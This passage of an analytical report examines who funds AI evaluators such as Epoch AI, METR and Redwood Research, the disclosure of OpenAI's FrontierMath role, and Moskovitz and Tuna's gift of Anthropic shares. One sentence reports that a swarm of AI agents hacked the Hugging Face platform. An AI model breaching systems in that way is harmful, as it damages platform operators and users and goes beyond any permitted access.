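Epoch AI's conflict was simpler, because the company whose models it was testing had paid for the test. Its FrontierMath benchmark is a set of very hard mathematics problems, most of them unpublished so that AI models cannot learn the answers in advance. The dates below come mainly from Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

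| Date | What happened | What people outside Epoch and OpenAI could know |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2024 | OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, and mathematicians wrote them for pay | Many of the mathematicians did not know that OpenAI was involved |
| November 2024 | Epoch announced FrontierMath, having asked OpenAI for permission to name it | Nothing about OpenAI's role |
| December 2024 | OpenAI gave permission shortly before it announced its o3 model, and Epoch updated its paper | OpenAI had funded the work, but not that it owned the problems or could see the answers |
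| January 2025 | A forum post spread the news, and Epoch published its clarification | The funding, ownership and access terms |

The timing in December made things worse, because readers learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark just as the company was using it to advertise a breakthrough. OpenAI had announced that o3 solved about 25 per cent of the problems, compared with 2 per cent for earlier models.

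The forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that Epoch had not told the contractors even then. According to the post, some of the paper's named authors had not known about the funding either. Most people had assumed that only Epoch would hold the questions and answers. The post argued that mathematicians deserved to know who was paying before they agreed to take part, because their problems might help a company build more capable AI.

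In its clarification, Epoch confirmed that OpenAI owned all 300 problems and had access to the statements and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. Epoch did not mention any written ban on training on the problems, and the clarification contains no evidence that OpenAI did so. But even without training on them, a company with the answers can check its progress against them as often as it likes, which its competitors cannot do.

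Epoch admitted that its communication with contributors should have been "more systematic and transparent". Its contract stopped it from naming OpenAI in public without permission, but not from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch's larger mistake was probably signing a contract that let the company being tested decide when the public learned of its role.

Epoch then adopted two disclosure rules. It would let contributors see, before they started work, which industry sponsor was paying and what access that sponsor had. It would also publish sponsorship and access agreements without waiting to be asked.

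The holdout set is a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone reading a disclosure. OpenAI gets the statements of its 50 problems but not the solutions. If OpenAI's models did far better on the other 250 problems, Epoch would have reason to suspect that access to the solutions had helped. With only 50 problems, though, a model with a true success rate of 25 per cent would typically score about six percentage points above or below that by chance, so the comparison can detect a large unfair advantage but not a modest one. Epoch was still finalising the set in January 2025, after o3's result had been widely reported.

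Epoch kept OpenAI's funding and, in the same statement, disclosed a further commission for even harder problems. Some mathematicians wanted more independence from OpenAI. On a discussion board for users of the proof checker Lean, Ericson (2025) proposed in *Open open benchmarks* that members build their own tests without confidentiality agreements, writing, "There's no money in it, but that would be the point." Another member pointed out that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard was already creating a benchmark.

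Disclosure has worked fairly well for FrontierMath since then. Our World in Data, which republishes the scores, states beside them that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has models among those tested.

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists general funding from Coefficient Giving of $8.5 million in April 2025, when the funder was still called Open Philanthropy, and about $26 million over three grants in 2026. This money makes Epoch less dependent on OpenAI, though Epoch compares OpenAI's models with Anthropic's and gets much of its income through a funder whose main donors invested in Anthropic. Epoch publishes the grants, but a reader has to already know about the investment to see the possible conflict of interest.

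### How METR pays for its work

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. It began as part of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. An early version of METR's website listed Karnofsky and the centre's head, Paul Christiano, as advisers.

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and it refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It does accept what it calls "significant free tokens" (the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models) and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering.

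Elizabeth Barnes, who founded and leads METR, had earlier described a looser policy, under which METR accepted employees' donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. People with shares in the companies METR tested could therefore have supplied almost half its budget. The present ban costs METR more every year, because these employees are becoming some of the richest potential donors to AI safety.

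Barnes herself had a financial interest because she held OpenAI equity. She has said that OpenAI would not let her donate it, put it in a donor-advised fund or give it to another employee, and that she would have sold it sooner if she had been given more chances. While she waited to sell, she made a legally binding pledge in September 2021 to donate 80 per cent of it, which left her able to profit only from the remaining fifth.

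METR has many donors outside the AI companies. Those it names include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, which are not among effective altruism's usual funders.

The companies' permission is harder to replace. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team the kind of access its own employees have. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at the company from August to October and interviewed about 15 of its employees. METR took free tokens but no payment.

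METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared in November. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its broad conclusions, and had secured the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. This disclosure is useful because readers learn how much they are taking on trust, though they still cannot check the redacted evidence.

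Some evaluators disagree with refusing payment. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work, as they are in older industries. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. METR's refusal of cash removes one source of pressure, because a paid evaluator can lose its contract as well as its access.

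### The charge that METR depends on Anthropic's shareholders

In September 2026, Dario Amodei suggested METR as an example of the outside evaluators who should work inside AI companies. Within days, critics argued that METR was not independent of his own company, Anthropic.

In a post on X on 14 September, the commentator Kevin Bass (2026) called for a congressional investigation. He argued that Good Ventures now had most of its wealth in Anthropic stock and funded the organisations that funded METR, so METR could not afford to let Anthropic fail. He concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll", which is wrong as a description of who pays it. His underlying argument is about an Anthropic shareholder's charity and does not depend on his figures for the stake being exact.

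Two days later, Gyges (2026) published a more careful version of the criticism in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Gyges acknowledged that METR had mostly cut its direct tie to Coefficient Giving, but pointed to $10 million METR had received from a RAND programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspected that everyone involved had expected the money to end up at METR, but admitted having no proof. METR's website lists its supporters but not how much each gave, so readers cannot tell from it what share of METR's budget the $10 million supplied.

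Gyges also argued that free tokens are a form of payment, because tokens are AI companies' main product and METR received millions of dollars' worth. This is partly right, since METR would have to raise more money if it bought the tokens. But an evaluator has to use a model to test it, and METR could not pay salaries or rent with tokens. Free tokens therefore make METR somewhat dependent on the company that provides them, but less than the same amount in cash would.

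METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges noted that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would normally have to withdraw from the audit, and suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly.

Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that METR said it took no funding from frontier labs. Axios had also pointed out that a lead outside investigator of a security breach involving OpenAI was married to Christiano, who had since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. Both replies concern METR's relationship with the companies, and METR does not appear to have answered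 the charge about shareholders.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is a clearer example of that charge than Good Ventures. METR names the fund among its supporters, and one of the fund's backers, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round. This connection between an early Anthropic investor and METR is more direct than the one through Coefficient Giving and RAND, and METR publishes it on its website.

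Dependence on a shareholder is usually weaker than dependence on the company. If METR published a damaging report, Anthropic could end its access the same day. A donor who wanted to punish METR for a fall in Anthropic's share price would have to care more about the shares than about the safety work the donation was for, and would have to act through one or two organisations with their own staff and donors. Nobody has shown that this has happened. The worry is better founded for the field as a whole, because evaluators know that a fall in Anthropic's value could shrink many of their budgets at once.

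### Redwood Research and a rival company

METR has a long list of donors, but Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they misbehave, has relied much more on one. It received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to Semafor. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts earlier support from Open Philanthropy at roughly $25 million and reports that Redwood's annual revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The critique is unreliable on Coefficient's totals, since it gives $336 million as both the funder's AI safety grants and its giving to all causes. But the drop in Redwood's revenue comes from a tax filing, and it shows how much a nonprofit's income can depend on when one funder makes its grants.

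A large grant paid in advance also protects a grantee from pressure by its funder until it needs another grant. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024, so $36 million would last more than 12 years at that rate, though Redwood presumably plans to grow. While the money lasted, Redwood could publish something its funder disliked and still pay its researchers.

Redwood's work on OpenAI shows that a shareholder can have an interest in either a lenient or a harsh review. After a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyse the breach. An Anthropic shareholder might want a lenient report on Anthropic, but would have no reason to want one on OpenAI, its chief competitor. There is no sign that this affected Redwood's analysis, but it gives OpenAI as much reason as the public to ask who funds its outside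 reviewers.

When asked about the rivalry between the two companies, Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Semafor, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He added that he did not think his organisation had the same personal stakes in the rivalry as others did. His statement is accurate about who controls Coefficient, but it omits the financial interest that came with the donors' investment. That interest continued in another form after the donors moved the shares to a nonprofit.

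### Which kind of dependence disclosure addresses

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organisations that includes METR, has a 19-page standard, AEF-1, on how its members can stay independent of the companies they test. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has criticised the forum's ties to the industry, reviewed the document in December 2026.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found that the checklist covers evaluators who work for the company while testing it, but not those who recently left or are discussing a job there. One of the evaluators in METR's November assessment was in job talks with Anthropic, and METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question about employment. METR had disclosed the talks in its own report, so the example Bak-Coleman uses against the checklist also shows that METR disclosed more than the checklist required. By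 comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

The standard also mainly covers ties to the company being tested. It would require an evaluator to disclose a competitor's stake in the evaluator, which matters for Goodfire, which took investment from Anthropic in 2025 and became an assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. But Bak-Coleman found that an evaluator's donors may own stakes in AI companies without anyone having to disclose them. Anthropic's own criteria have a similar gap. They call for evaluators who hold no equity in Anthropic and do not depend on it, but don't cover the finances of the evaluators' donors.

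Existing disclosure rules therefore cover dependence on the company being tested, but mostly not dependence on its shareholders. Public donor lists do not solve this, because a reader who sees RAND or a pooled fund on a list has to trace the money back another two steps to find a connection to Anthropic. Evaluators could fix much of this by asking their largest donors what they own and publishing the answers in each report, along with each donor's share of the budget.

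METR's conflict policy could already support such a rule. Its test is whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details of a conflict. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) applied this test to donors and thought the answer was plainly yes. He asked how people would feel about evaluators of BP and Shell who lived on money from oil investors' charities. He expected defenders to reply that some of the billionaires had moved their shares into charitable vehicles, but thought this would not help, because he objected to the structure and how it looks to the public.

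The problem goes beyond a few well-known groups. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports developers publish about their models. The developers did 68 per cent of the evaluations themselves. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources paid for much of the rest, though the study could count only disclosed funding.

An evaluator that disclosed more would still need its funders' money, but the record of SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on their safety practices, suggests that such an evaluator's work can still have value. SaferAI's main funder is Tallinn, and it consistently ranks Anthropic first, which looks bad. But it has also lowered Anthropic's score three times, and it publishes its method, so sceptics can check and dispute its grades regardless of who paid for them. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR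 can check the evidence that Anthropic redacted in November.

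## Moskovitz and Tuna move their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit

Much of the criticism of Open Philanthropy, Horizon and METR stems from the Anthropic shares that Moskovitz acquired in 2021. He and Tuna gave the shares to a nonprofit in early 2025, so they can no longer personally profit from them. They have not named the nonprofit. The shares' value has since grown from an estimated $500 million to billions of dollars.

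### From the first investment to the stock market listing

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021 and served as a non-voting observer on its board. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he said he had invested for the same reason he funded nonprofits, to address the safety and security of advanced AI. He thought strategic investments could draw attention to these problems. He also pledged that any returns would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work".

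Nobody could enforce the pledge. Moskovitz still owned the shares, and he could have changed his mind at any time before or after selling them. Giving them to a nonprofit made the pledge very hard to undo.

The couple do not seem to have announced the gift when they made it. It became widely known in November 2025, when Forbes reported that they had moved a stake worth an estimated $500 million into a "non-profit vehicle" early that year. Tuna said they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Few of the funders and experts accused of conflicts have linked an action to the criticism so plainly. But the gift could not dispel that perception while few people knew about it. For most of 2025, someone who wrote that Moskovitz stood to profit personally from Anthropic would have been wrong, with no obvious way to find out.

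Some later accounts give the date the gift was reported as the date it was made. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, for example, dates the transfer to November 2025 and describes it as a $500 million portion of the stake. Forbes referred to the whole stake, and the couple's spokesman has since confirmed the earlier date.

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) called the offering the biggest public stock offering ever. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the shares were offered at $83 and closed at $88.91 on the second day.

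The New York Times published an article about Moskovitz that day. Jacobine (2026) reposted its opening on LessWrong in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," Moskovitz told the newspaper. He added that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". He had already expressed similar worries in several social media posts.

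Mike Levine, who had answered Politico's questions for Open Philanthropy in 2023, now spoke for the couple. He told the Times that they had given the stake away so they would not personally profit from selling it on the public market. He declined to name the nonprofit.

### The claim that Good Ventures holds $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock

In a post two months before the listing, Kevin Bass wrote that Good Ventures owned the Anthropic shares, that they were worth more than $7.7 billion, and that they made up most of the foundation's portfolio.

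The value appears to be calculated from Forbes's estimate of $500 million. Anthropic's valuation rose by a factor of about 15.7, from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion a little over a year later, according to Fortune (2026). Multiplying $500 million by that factor gives roughly $7.8 billion.

This method probably overestimates the stake's value. Anthropic issued new shares to investors as it raised money, so the company's total value grew faster than the value of each existing share. Forbes's $500 million could also be the value either at the time of the gift or in November 2025, when Anthropic was worth far more than in March. If it was the later value, the shares had less time to grow and would now be worth less than Bass thought. But Forbes's figure may also be too low. Longterm Wiki guesses, without a primary source, that Moskovitz owned between 0.8 and 2.5 per cent of Anthropic.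 The lower end matches Forbes's figure at the March 2025 valuation, and the upper end would make the stake three times as large. The Times wrote only that the stake would be worth "billions", and the public evidence doesn't support a much more precise figure.

Anthropic's market value has also been unstable. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, put it at about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and closer to $1 trillion nine days later. If those figures are comparable, a 0.8 per cent stake fell from about $14 billion to $8 billion.

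Good Ventures' tax returns do not confirm that it owns the shares. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists returns through the year ending June 2024, when the foundation had $7.94 billion in total assets. The couple made the gift at least six months later, so these returns could not include it. The next return, for the year ending June 2025, was due in May 2026 with the usual extension. If Good Ventures received the shares directly, that return should list the gift and the investment.

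Levine's refusal to name the nonprofit is weak evidence that it isn't Good Ventures, since there would be little point in hiding something the foundation must disclose in its tax return. The evidence is weak because spokespeople often decline to discuss private finances out of habit.

Bass's claim that Anthropic stock makes up most of the portfolio is doubtful even if he is right about who owns the stock and what it is worth. In November 2025 Forbes put Good Ventures' assets at about $10 billion. If that included the Anthropic stake at $500 million, the foundation had $9.5 billion in other assets. Adding $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock would bring the total to $17.2 billion, with Anthropic making up 45 per cent. The stock could still have become the majority if the foundation's other investments had fallen or it had spent much of them, but nobody has published figures that show this.

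### US rules for a nonprofit that owns shares

"Nonprofit" is a broad term in American law, and both the rules and the amount of public information depend on the type.

| Possible holder | Dealings with the donors | Limits on owning a business | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Almost all forbidden, even at a fair price | Yes | Investments, grants, directors and large donors |
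| Donor-advised fund | Grants may not give donors more than a trivial benefit | Yes | The managing charity's totals, but not whose account holds what |
| Social welfare organisation, which may lobby freely | Allowed at a fair price | No special limit | Finances and larger grants, but usually not individual shares or donors' names |

Good Ventures is a private foundation, the type of nonprofit with the strictest rules. If a private foundation holds the shares, the ban on self-dealing prevents Moskovitz and Tuna from buying them back, using them as security for a loan or taking any of the proceeds. A donor who breaks the rule owes a tax of 10 per cent of the amount involved for each year, and 200 per cent if they don't reverse the deal.

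A separate American rule on "excess business holdings" generally bars a foundation and its insiders from together owning more than 20 per cent of a company's voting stock. Congress introduced it in 1969, partly to stop families from controlling companies through charities. A foundation that goes over the limit because of a gift has five years to sell the excess, and the tax authorities can allow longer. Even Longterm Wiki's highest estimate of the Anthropic stake is far below 20 per cent, so this rule would probably never force a sale.

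Good Ventures Foundation answered questions about both rules in its return for the year to June 2023. It reported no sales, loans or other listed dealings with insiders. It owned more than 2 per cent of at least one business, the level at which a foundation must check whether its holdings exceed the limit, but it reported no excess. These answers show that the foundation was following the usual rules before the gift. They don't cover the Anthropic shares, which Moskovitz and Tuna still owned.

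One of these rules stops donors from taking money out of a foundation, and the other stops them from using it to control a company. Neither addresses the critics' main worry. No federal rule caps how much of a foundation's wealth can depend on one company. Foundations can be taxed on investments that endanger their charitable work, but the tax generally does not apply to shares they received as gifts. State law usually tells charities to spread their investments, with an exception for special circumstances. A foundation could therefore hold billions of dollars of Anthropic stock for decades without breaking these rules.

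The returns also list Good Ventures' directors as Tuna, Moskovitz and Divesh Makan, none of whom takes a salary. If the foundation holds the shares, the couple have two of the three votes on when to sell.

Makan may have a further conflict of interest. When Anthropic announced a large funding round in 2025, Divesh Makan spoke for ICONIQ, the investment firm that led it. He is probably the same person, since ICONIQ built its business by managing money for early Facebook executives. In that case, his firm would profit from Anthropic's success while he helped govern a foundation that pays for advice on AI policy. Moskovitz and Tuna's gift could not affect this interest, because it was never theirs. The natural remedy would be for Makan to recuse himself from decisions about AI, but the public parts of the returns do not show whether he does.

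### Giving the shares away compared with selling them

The gift removed the personal financial interest that Politico described in 2023, though the couple may have received a tax benefit, as most large donors do. They avoided tax on the increase in the shares' value and may also have deducted the gift from their income. They could deduct the full market value, within annual limits, if the holder is a public charity (including one that manages donor-advised funds), but only what they originally paid if it is a private foundation, because the shares were not yet publicly traded. Either way, the couple gave up far more than they could have saved in tax.

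But the nonprofit still gains when Anthropic does well. The couple had several other options.

| Option | The couple's personal interest | The charity's interest |
|---|---|---|
| Give the shares away, and let the charity keep them | Ends | Continues |
| Sell the shares and donate the proceeds | Ends | Never begins |
| Put the shares in a blind trust | Continues | Never begins, unless the couple later donate them |
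| Give the shares away with a fixed sale schedule | Ends | Shrinks to nothing by a known date |

Selling the shares is the cleanest solution. This was possible before the listing but harder, because the seller had to find a private buyer. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic shares once owned by the failed exchange FTX sold for $884 million in 2024, and the money went towards repaying FTX's customers.

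But if the charity had sold its shares for $500 million in early 2025, it would have missed about $7 billion of growth, by Bass's estimate. Forbes reports that the largest share of the couple's giving has gone to global health, including malaria and clean water. Selling early to make the charity independent could therefore have left less money for people with no connection to AI. Nobody knew in 2025 that the shares would rise so much, though, and the charity could just as easily have kept them and lost most of the money.

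A blind trust would not have helped much. In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages the owner's investments without saying what the trust holds, but Moskovitz would have known that he had put Anthropic shares in. For the same reason, under federal ethics rules, officials still have an interest in the assets they put into such a trust until they learn that the trustee has sold them. Any profit would also have belonged to the couple. If the charity were a private foundation, it could not easily set up its own blind trust either, because it would have to list its investments publicly every year.

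A fixed sale schedule is a compromise. The charity might commit to selling one-eighth of its shares every three months, whatever the price or the news, so that all of them would be gone after two years. It would still share in some of the growth, and nobody there could delay a sale in the hope of good news from Anthropic. If it published the schedule, outsiders could see how large its stake was at any time. But it might have to sell some shares at bad prices.

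Before the listing, Moskovitz and Tuna had a reasonable excuse for not choosing a schedule for selling the shares, since a private company's shares are hard to sell in regular amounts. That excuse is now much weaker, although early investors often have to wait several months after a listing to sell. The couple have not published a schedule or said whether the nonprofit has sold any shares.

Moskovitz's original reason for investing does not justify keeping the shares either. He hoped that a sympathetic investor could help to promote safety. But *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the founders keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint most of the directors. A nonprofit with about 1 per cent of the shares has almost no power to make the company slow down. It could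 still speak as a shareholder, but Moskovitz can get an article in The New York Times without owning any stock. The best remaining reason to keep the shares is that they might rise further and pay for more grants, but critics are worried about that same financial interest.

### What happens to grants if the shares halve

Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, 60 per cent of it in one company. If that company's shares halve in value, the foundation loses $3 billion, or 30 per cent of its assets. American private foundations generally have to spend about 5 per cent of their investments on charity each year. If this foundation spends exactly that much, its annual budget falls from $500 million to $350 million.

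New grants could fall by more than 30 per cent. If the foundation had already promised $200 million for that year, the money left for new grants would fall by half, from $300 million to $150 million.

The loss is smaller if less of the money is in one company. The table below shows the same calculation for several estimates of the couple's position, each with an assumed budget of $500 million a year. The two middle rows use Bass's unconfirmed $7.7 billion.

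| Pool of money | Share in Anthropic | Fall in assets if the shares halve | Annual grants lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The foundation in the example | 60% | 30% | $150 million |
| Good Ventures, if it holds $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock | 45% | 22% | $112 million |
| Good Ventures and Moskovitz's personal fortune together | 27% | 14% | $68 million |
| Good Ventures in November 2025, if it held the $500 million stake | 5% | 2.5% | $12.5 million |

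The third row may be the most useful guide to the long run. Forbes put Moskovitz's personal fortune at another $11 billion, and the couple want to give away the vast majority of everything they have. If Anthropic collapsed, they could offset some of the loss by moving money into the foundation sooner. But much of that fortune is also in technology companies, so it might fall at the same time.

A foundation's budget also doesn't have to rise and fall with its assets each year. Good Ventures' assets fell from $4.38 billion in June 2021 to $4 billion in June 2022, but its charitable spending doubled, from $168 million to $344 million. The foundation in the example could keep its budget at $500 million by spending about 7 per cent of its remaining assets instead of 5. It could do this for many years before running out of money, which would give it time to warn its grantees.

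Some other foundations also hold much of their money in one company. Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest and Nicola Forrest, had A$7 billion in June 2025, about 53 per cent of it in Fortescue, the mining company he founded. Those shares also produced almost three-quarters of its investment income that year. Minderoo says it is diversifying. Its concentration is at least as large as the one Bass alleges at Good Ventures, but it reports the number of shares it holds and their value.

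### Whether grantees can judge Anthropic freely

Bass's charge that METR depends on Anthropic's success is part of a larger theory about a feedback loop. According to this theory, as Anthropic grows, Good Ventures has more to spend on groups such as METR and the Tarbell Center. Their work makes AI seem more dangerous, which increases demand for evaluators and makes Anthropic's models seem more powerful.

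The charge of dependence is plausible for the field as a whole only if the nonprofit that holds the shares funds AI safety. Outsiders don't know whether it does, because they don't know which nonprofit it is.

The effect on any one grantee's judgement is probably small. Suppose an evaluator gets $5 million a year from a foundation with 45 per cent of its assets in Anthropic. The evaluator publishes a damaging report, Anthropic's shares fall by 10 per cent, and the foundation loses 4.5 per cent of its assets. If the foundation cut every grant by the same proportion, the evaluator would lose $225,000 a year. Hiding its findings would avoid that loss but risk its reputation, which is worth much more to it.

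The evaluator would lose far more if the donors were angry enough to withdraw the whole $5 million. At least for a single report, the donors' response to criticism of Anthropic therefore matters more than the company's share price.

In his statement to the Times on the day Anthropic listed, Moskovitz named the company and called for it to slow down. Punishing a grantee for giving the same advice would now embarrass him. Open Philanthropy had earlier published examples of its staff and grantees criticising leading AI companies, which suggests that tolerance of such criticism was not completely new.

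The statement has limits as evidence. Moskovitz called for every leading developer to slow down, which might leave Anthropic's position against its rivals unchanged. A grantee that wanted regulators to restrict Anthropic alone could not be sure of the same sympathy. Having already given the shares away, the couple could criticize more freely, but doing so also cost them nothing personally.

People in the AI safety field do criticize Anthropic openly. More than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day of the listing, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed". But Nolan does not report who funds these critics, so their criticism is only weak evidence about what the couple's grantees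 feel able to say.

Bass would probably not accept such criticism as evidence. In his theory, a lenient report shows that Anthropic's shareholders have captured the evaluators, and a frightening one is free advertising for Anthropic's models. He also treats Coxon's public warnings as a product of the loop. Because his theory can explain both praise and attacks, it is very hard to test, and the people he accuses have no way to clear themselves.

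Critics could test a narrower version of the charge by looking at what the nonprofit funds, but they would first need to know which nonprofit holds the shares. Funding a campaign to stop Anthropic from training more powerful models would be stronger evidence of independence than any statement to a newspaper, because the campaign's success could make the nonprofit much poorer. The critics would have a better case if the nonprofit supported many AI policy groups but never one that seriously threatened Anthropic's business.

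## Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, the month Moskovitz and Tuna's gift of Anthropic shares became widely known. It said it changed its name mainly because it was doing more work for other donors. That work had grown, but most of the new money went to global health, and Moskovitz and Tuna kept their seats on the board.

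### Earlier attempts to find more donors

For a while, effective altruism seemed to have two very large donors. In June 2024 Moskovitz recalled that when Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX appeared, "it felt like plurality was happening". After FTX collapsed in 2022, he became "quite fixated" on finding other funders again. Another participant in the discussion thought treating two funders as enough had been a mistake. Moskovitz said he had never thought two were enough, but had taken FTX as a sign that more would follow.

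FTX could have made grantees less dependent on Moskovitz, but it also owned a large stake in Anthropic, so the field's two biggest donors would have had the same financial conflict.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, blamed Open Philanthropy for some of the failure. He said he had worked for years on projects to bring in other funders, and that Open Philanthropy had declined to pay for them and repeatedly discouraged him from working on them. His examples were the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn and others, and Lightspeed Grants, which he built so that donors besides Tallinn could use the same grantmaking system.

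Someone asked why Open Philanthropy should have paid for either project when Tallinn was already a willing donor. Habryka answered that he had wanted money for development and running costs, not for the grants themselves, and hoped a better system would attract new large donors. He conceded that it was "not a crazy decision" to leave those costs to Tallinn. But he said he had stopped work on Lightspeed largely because Open Philanthropy ended its support for everything Lightcone did except LessWrong. He thought the discouragement had done more damage than the refusals, but it is hard to verify because he had mostly picked it up from casual conversations with staff.

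Moskovitz did not dispute this account. He wrote that he was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy "may have actively dissuaded" Habryka. He also wrote that the field had lost valuable time and that he accepted "a good deal of responsibility". He seems to have relied on Habryka's description, so his apology does not confirm what the staff said.

Open Philanthropy had tried to share grant decisions in other fields. In 2022 it awarded $150 million to other funders, including the Gates Foundation, to grant in areas they knew better. This gave more people a say over the money but did not bring in new donors. Open Philanthropy began exploring work with other donors in March 2024 and sped up those plans in June, when Good Ventures narrowed its grantmaking and Berger warned about relying on one funder.

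### The stated reasons for the new name

Naina Bajekal, who joined in summer 2024 as the organisation's first communications director, described the name change in Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). One of her priorities was to review how the organisation presented itself. At a meeting in February 2025, its leaders debated whether to keep the name and refresh the website or rebrand completely. They decided to look for a new name but adopt it only if they loved it. They hired a naming agency, liked its suggestion of "Coefficient Giving" immediately, and unveiled the name to staff at a retreat in October.

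The new name refers to a mathematical coefficient, which multiplies the number or variable beside it, as the organisation hopes to multiply the effect of a donation. "Co" also stands for collaboration and "efficient" for cost-effectiveness.

Bajekal's main reason for the change was that many outsiders still saw Open Philanthropy as synonymous with Good Ventures, which was "not quite true anymore". People also confused Open Philanthropy with other organisations. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, a staff member wrote that some journalists had thought it was part of OpenAI and some potential grantees had thought it was George Soros's Open Society Foundations.

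The confusion with OpenAI mattered because Open Philanthropy had been accused of serving AI companies. Ted Cruz had called it the "charitable arm" of OpenAI and Anthropic, and sharing the word "Open" with OpenAI could only make that mistake more likely. The new name removed one source of an apparent conflict of interest but did not change the donors' actual ties.

Bajekal also wrote that the word "Open" no longer fitted. When the organisation chose it in 2014, it published notes from nearly every conversation with experts and wrote frankly about its doubts over new hires. She explained that as the organisation grew, "that kind of radical transparency didn't scale well". It had begun disclosing less years before Politico's investigation, so the change was not a reaction to the article, but the explanation was still awkward for a funder whose critics wanted more disclosure.

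### What changed, and what stayed the same

The main practical change was that Open Philanthropy's programmes became funds that other donors could join. Alexander Berger's essay for Coefficient Giving (2025) described a ten-person partnerships team that offered free advice, tailored lists of possible grants, training for donors who wanted to learn about a field, and help with paperwork. He invited donors who wanted to give over $250,000 a year to get in touch, whereas in June 2024 he had asked for people interested in giving more than $1 million.

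Each fund's page lists the contributors who agree to be named and a selection of its grants. These selections replaced a single grants database. Good Ventures publishes its own grants, but outsiders now find it harder to see everything the organisation recommends. Outsiders also can't check whether anonymous donors own shares in AI companies, which makes it harder to judge whether a fund has reduced a conflict of interest.

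The mission, the method of choosing causes and the partnership with Good Ventures stayed the same, and Berger expected the partnership to grow. The forum post's answer to whether the relationship with effective altruism would change was "Nope". The organisation would keep funding the movement's community groups. The team responsible for much of that work kept its members and structure, though its projects were now split between two funds.

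### How a multi-donor fund works

The Lead Exposure Action Fund was the organisation's first fund to pool money from several donors, and it shows how much control those donors hand over. Lead poisoning mostly harms people in poorer countries, and philanthropists had been spending only about $15 million a year to fight it.

GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had paid for some early projects, with encouraging results. According to Coefficient Giving's *Multidonor funds*, the staff began writing a four-year strategy in 2023 and recruited 12 philanthropic partners over the following year. In *Announcing the Lead Exposure Action Fund*, Berger, Oehlsen and colleagues (2024) credited one of the donors, Lucy Southworth, with the idea of pooling the money and called the fund Open Philanthropy's biggest experiment yet in working with other donors.

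The fund launched in September 2024 with $104 million in commitments, which later grew to more than $125 million. Open Philanthropy's *LEAF* records a Good Ventures grant of $20 million over four years. Unless Good Ventures has added to that, it supplied less than a fifth of the money, and the Gates Foundation, Southworth and others supplied the rest.

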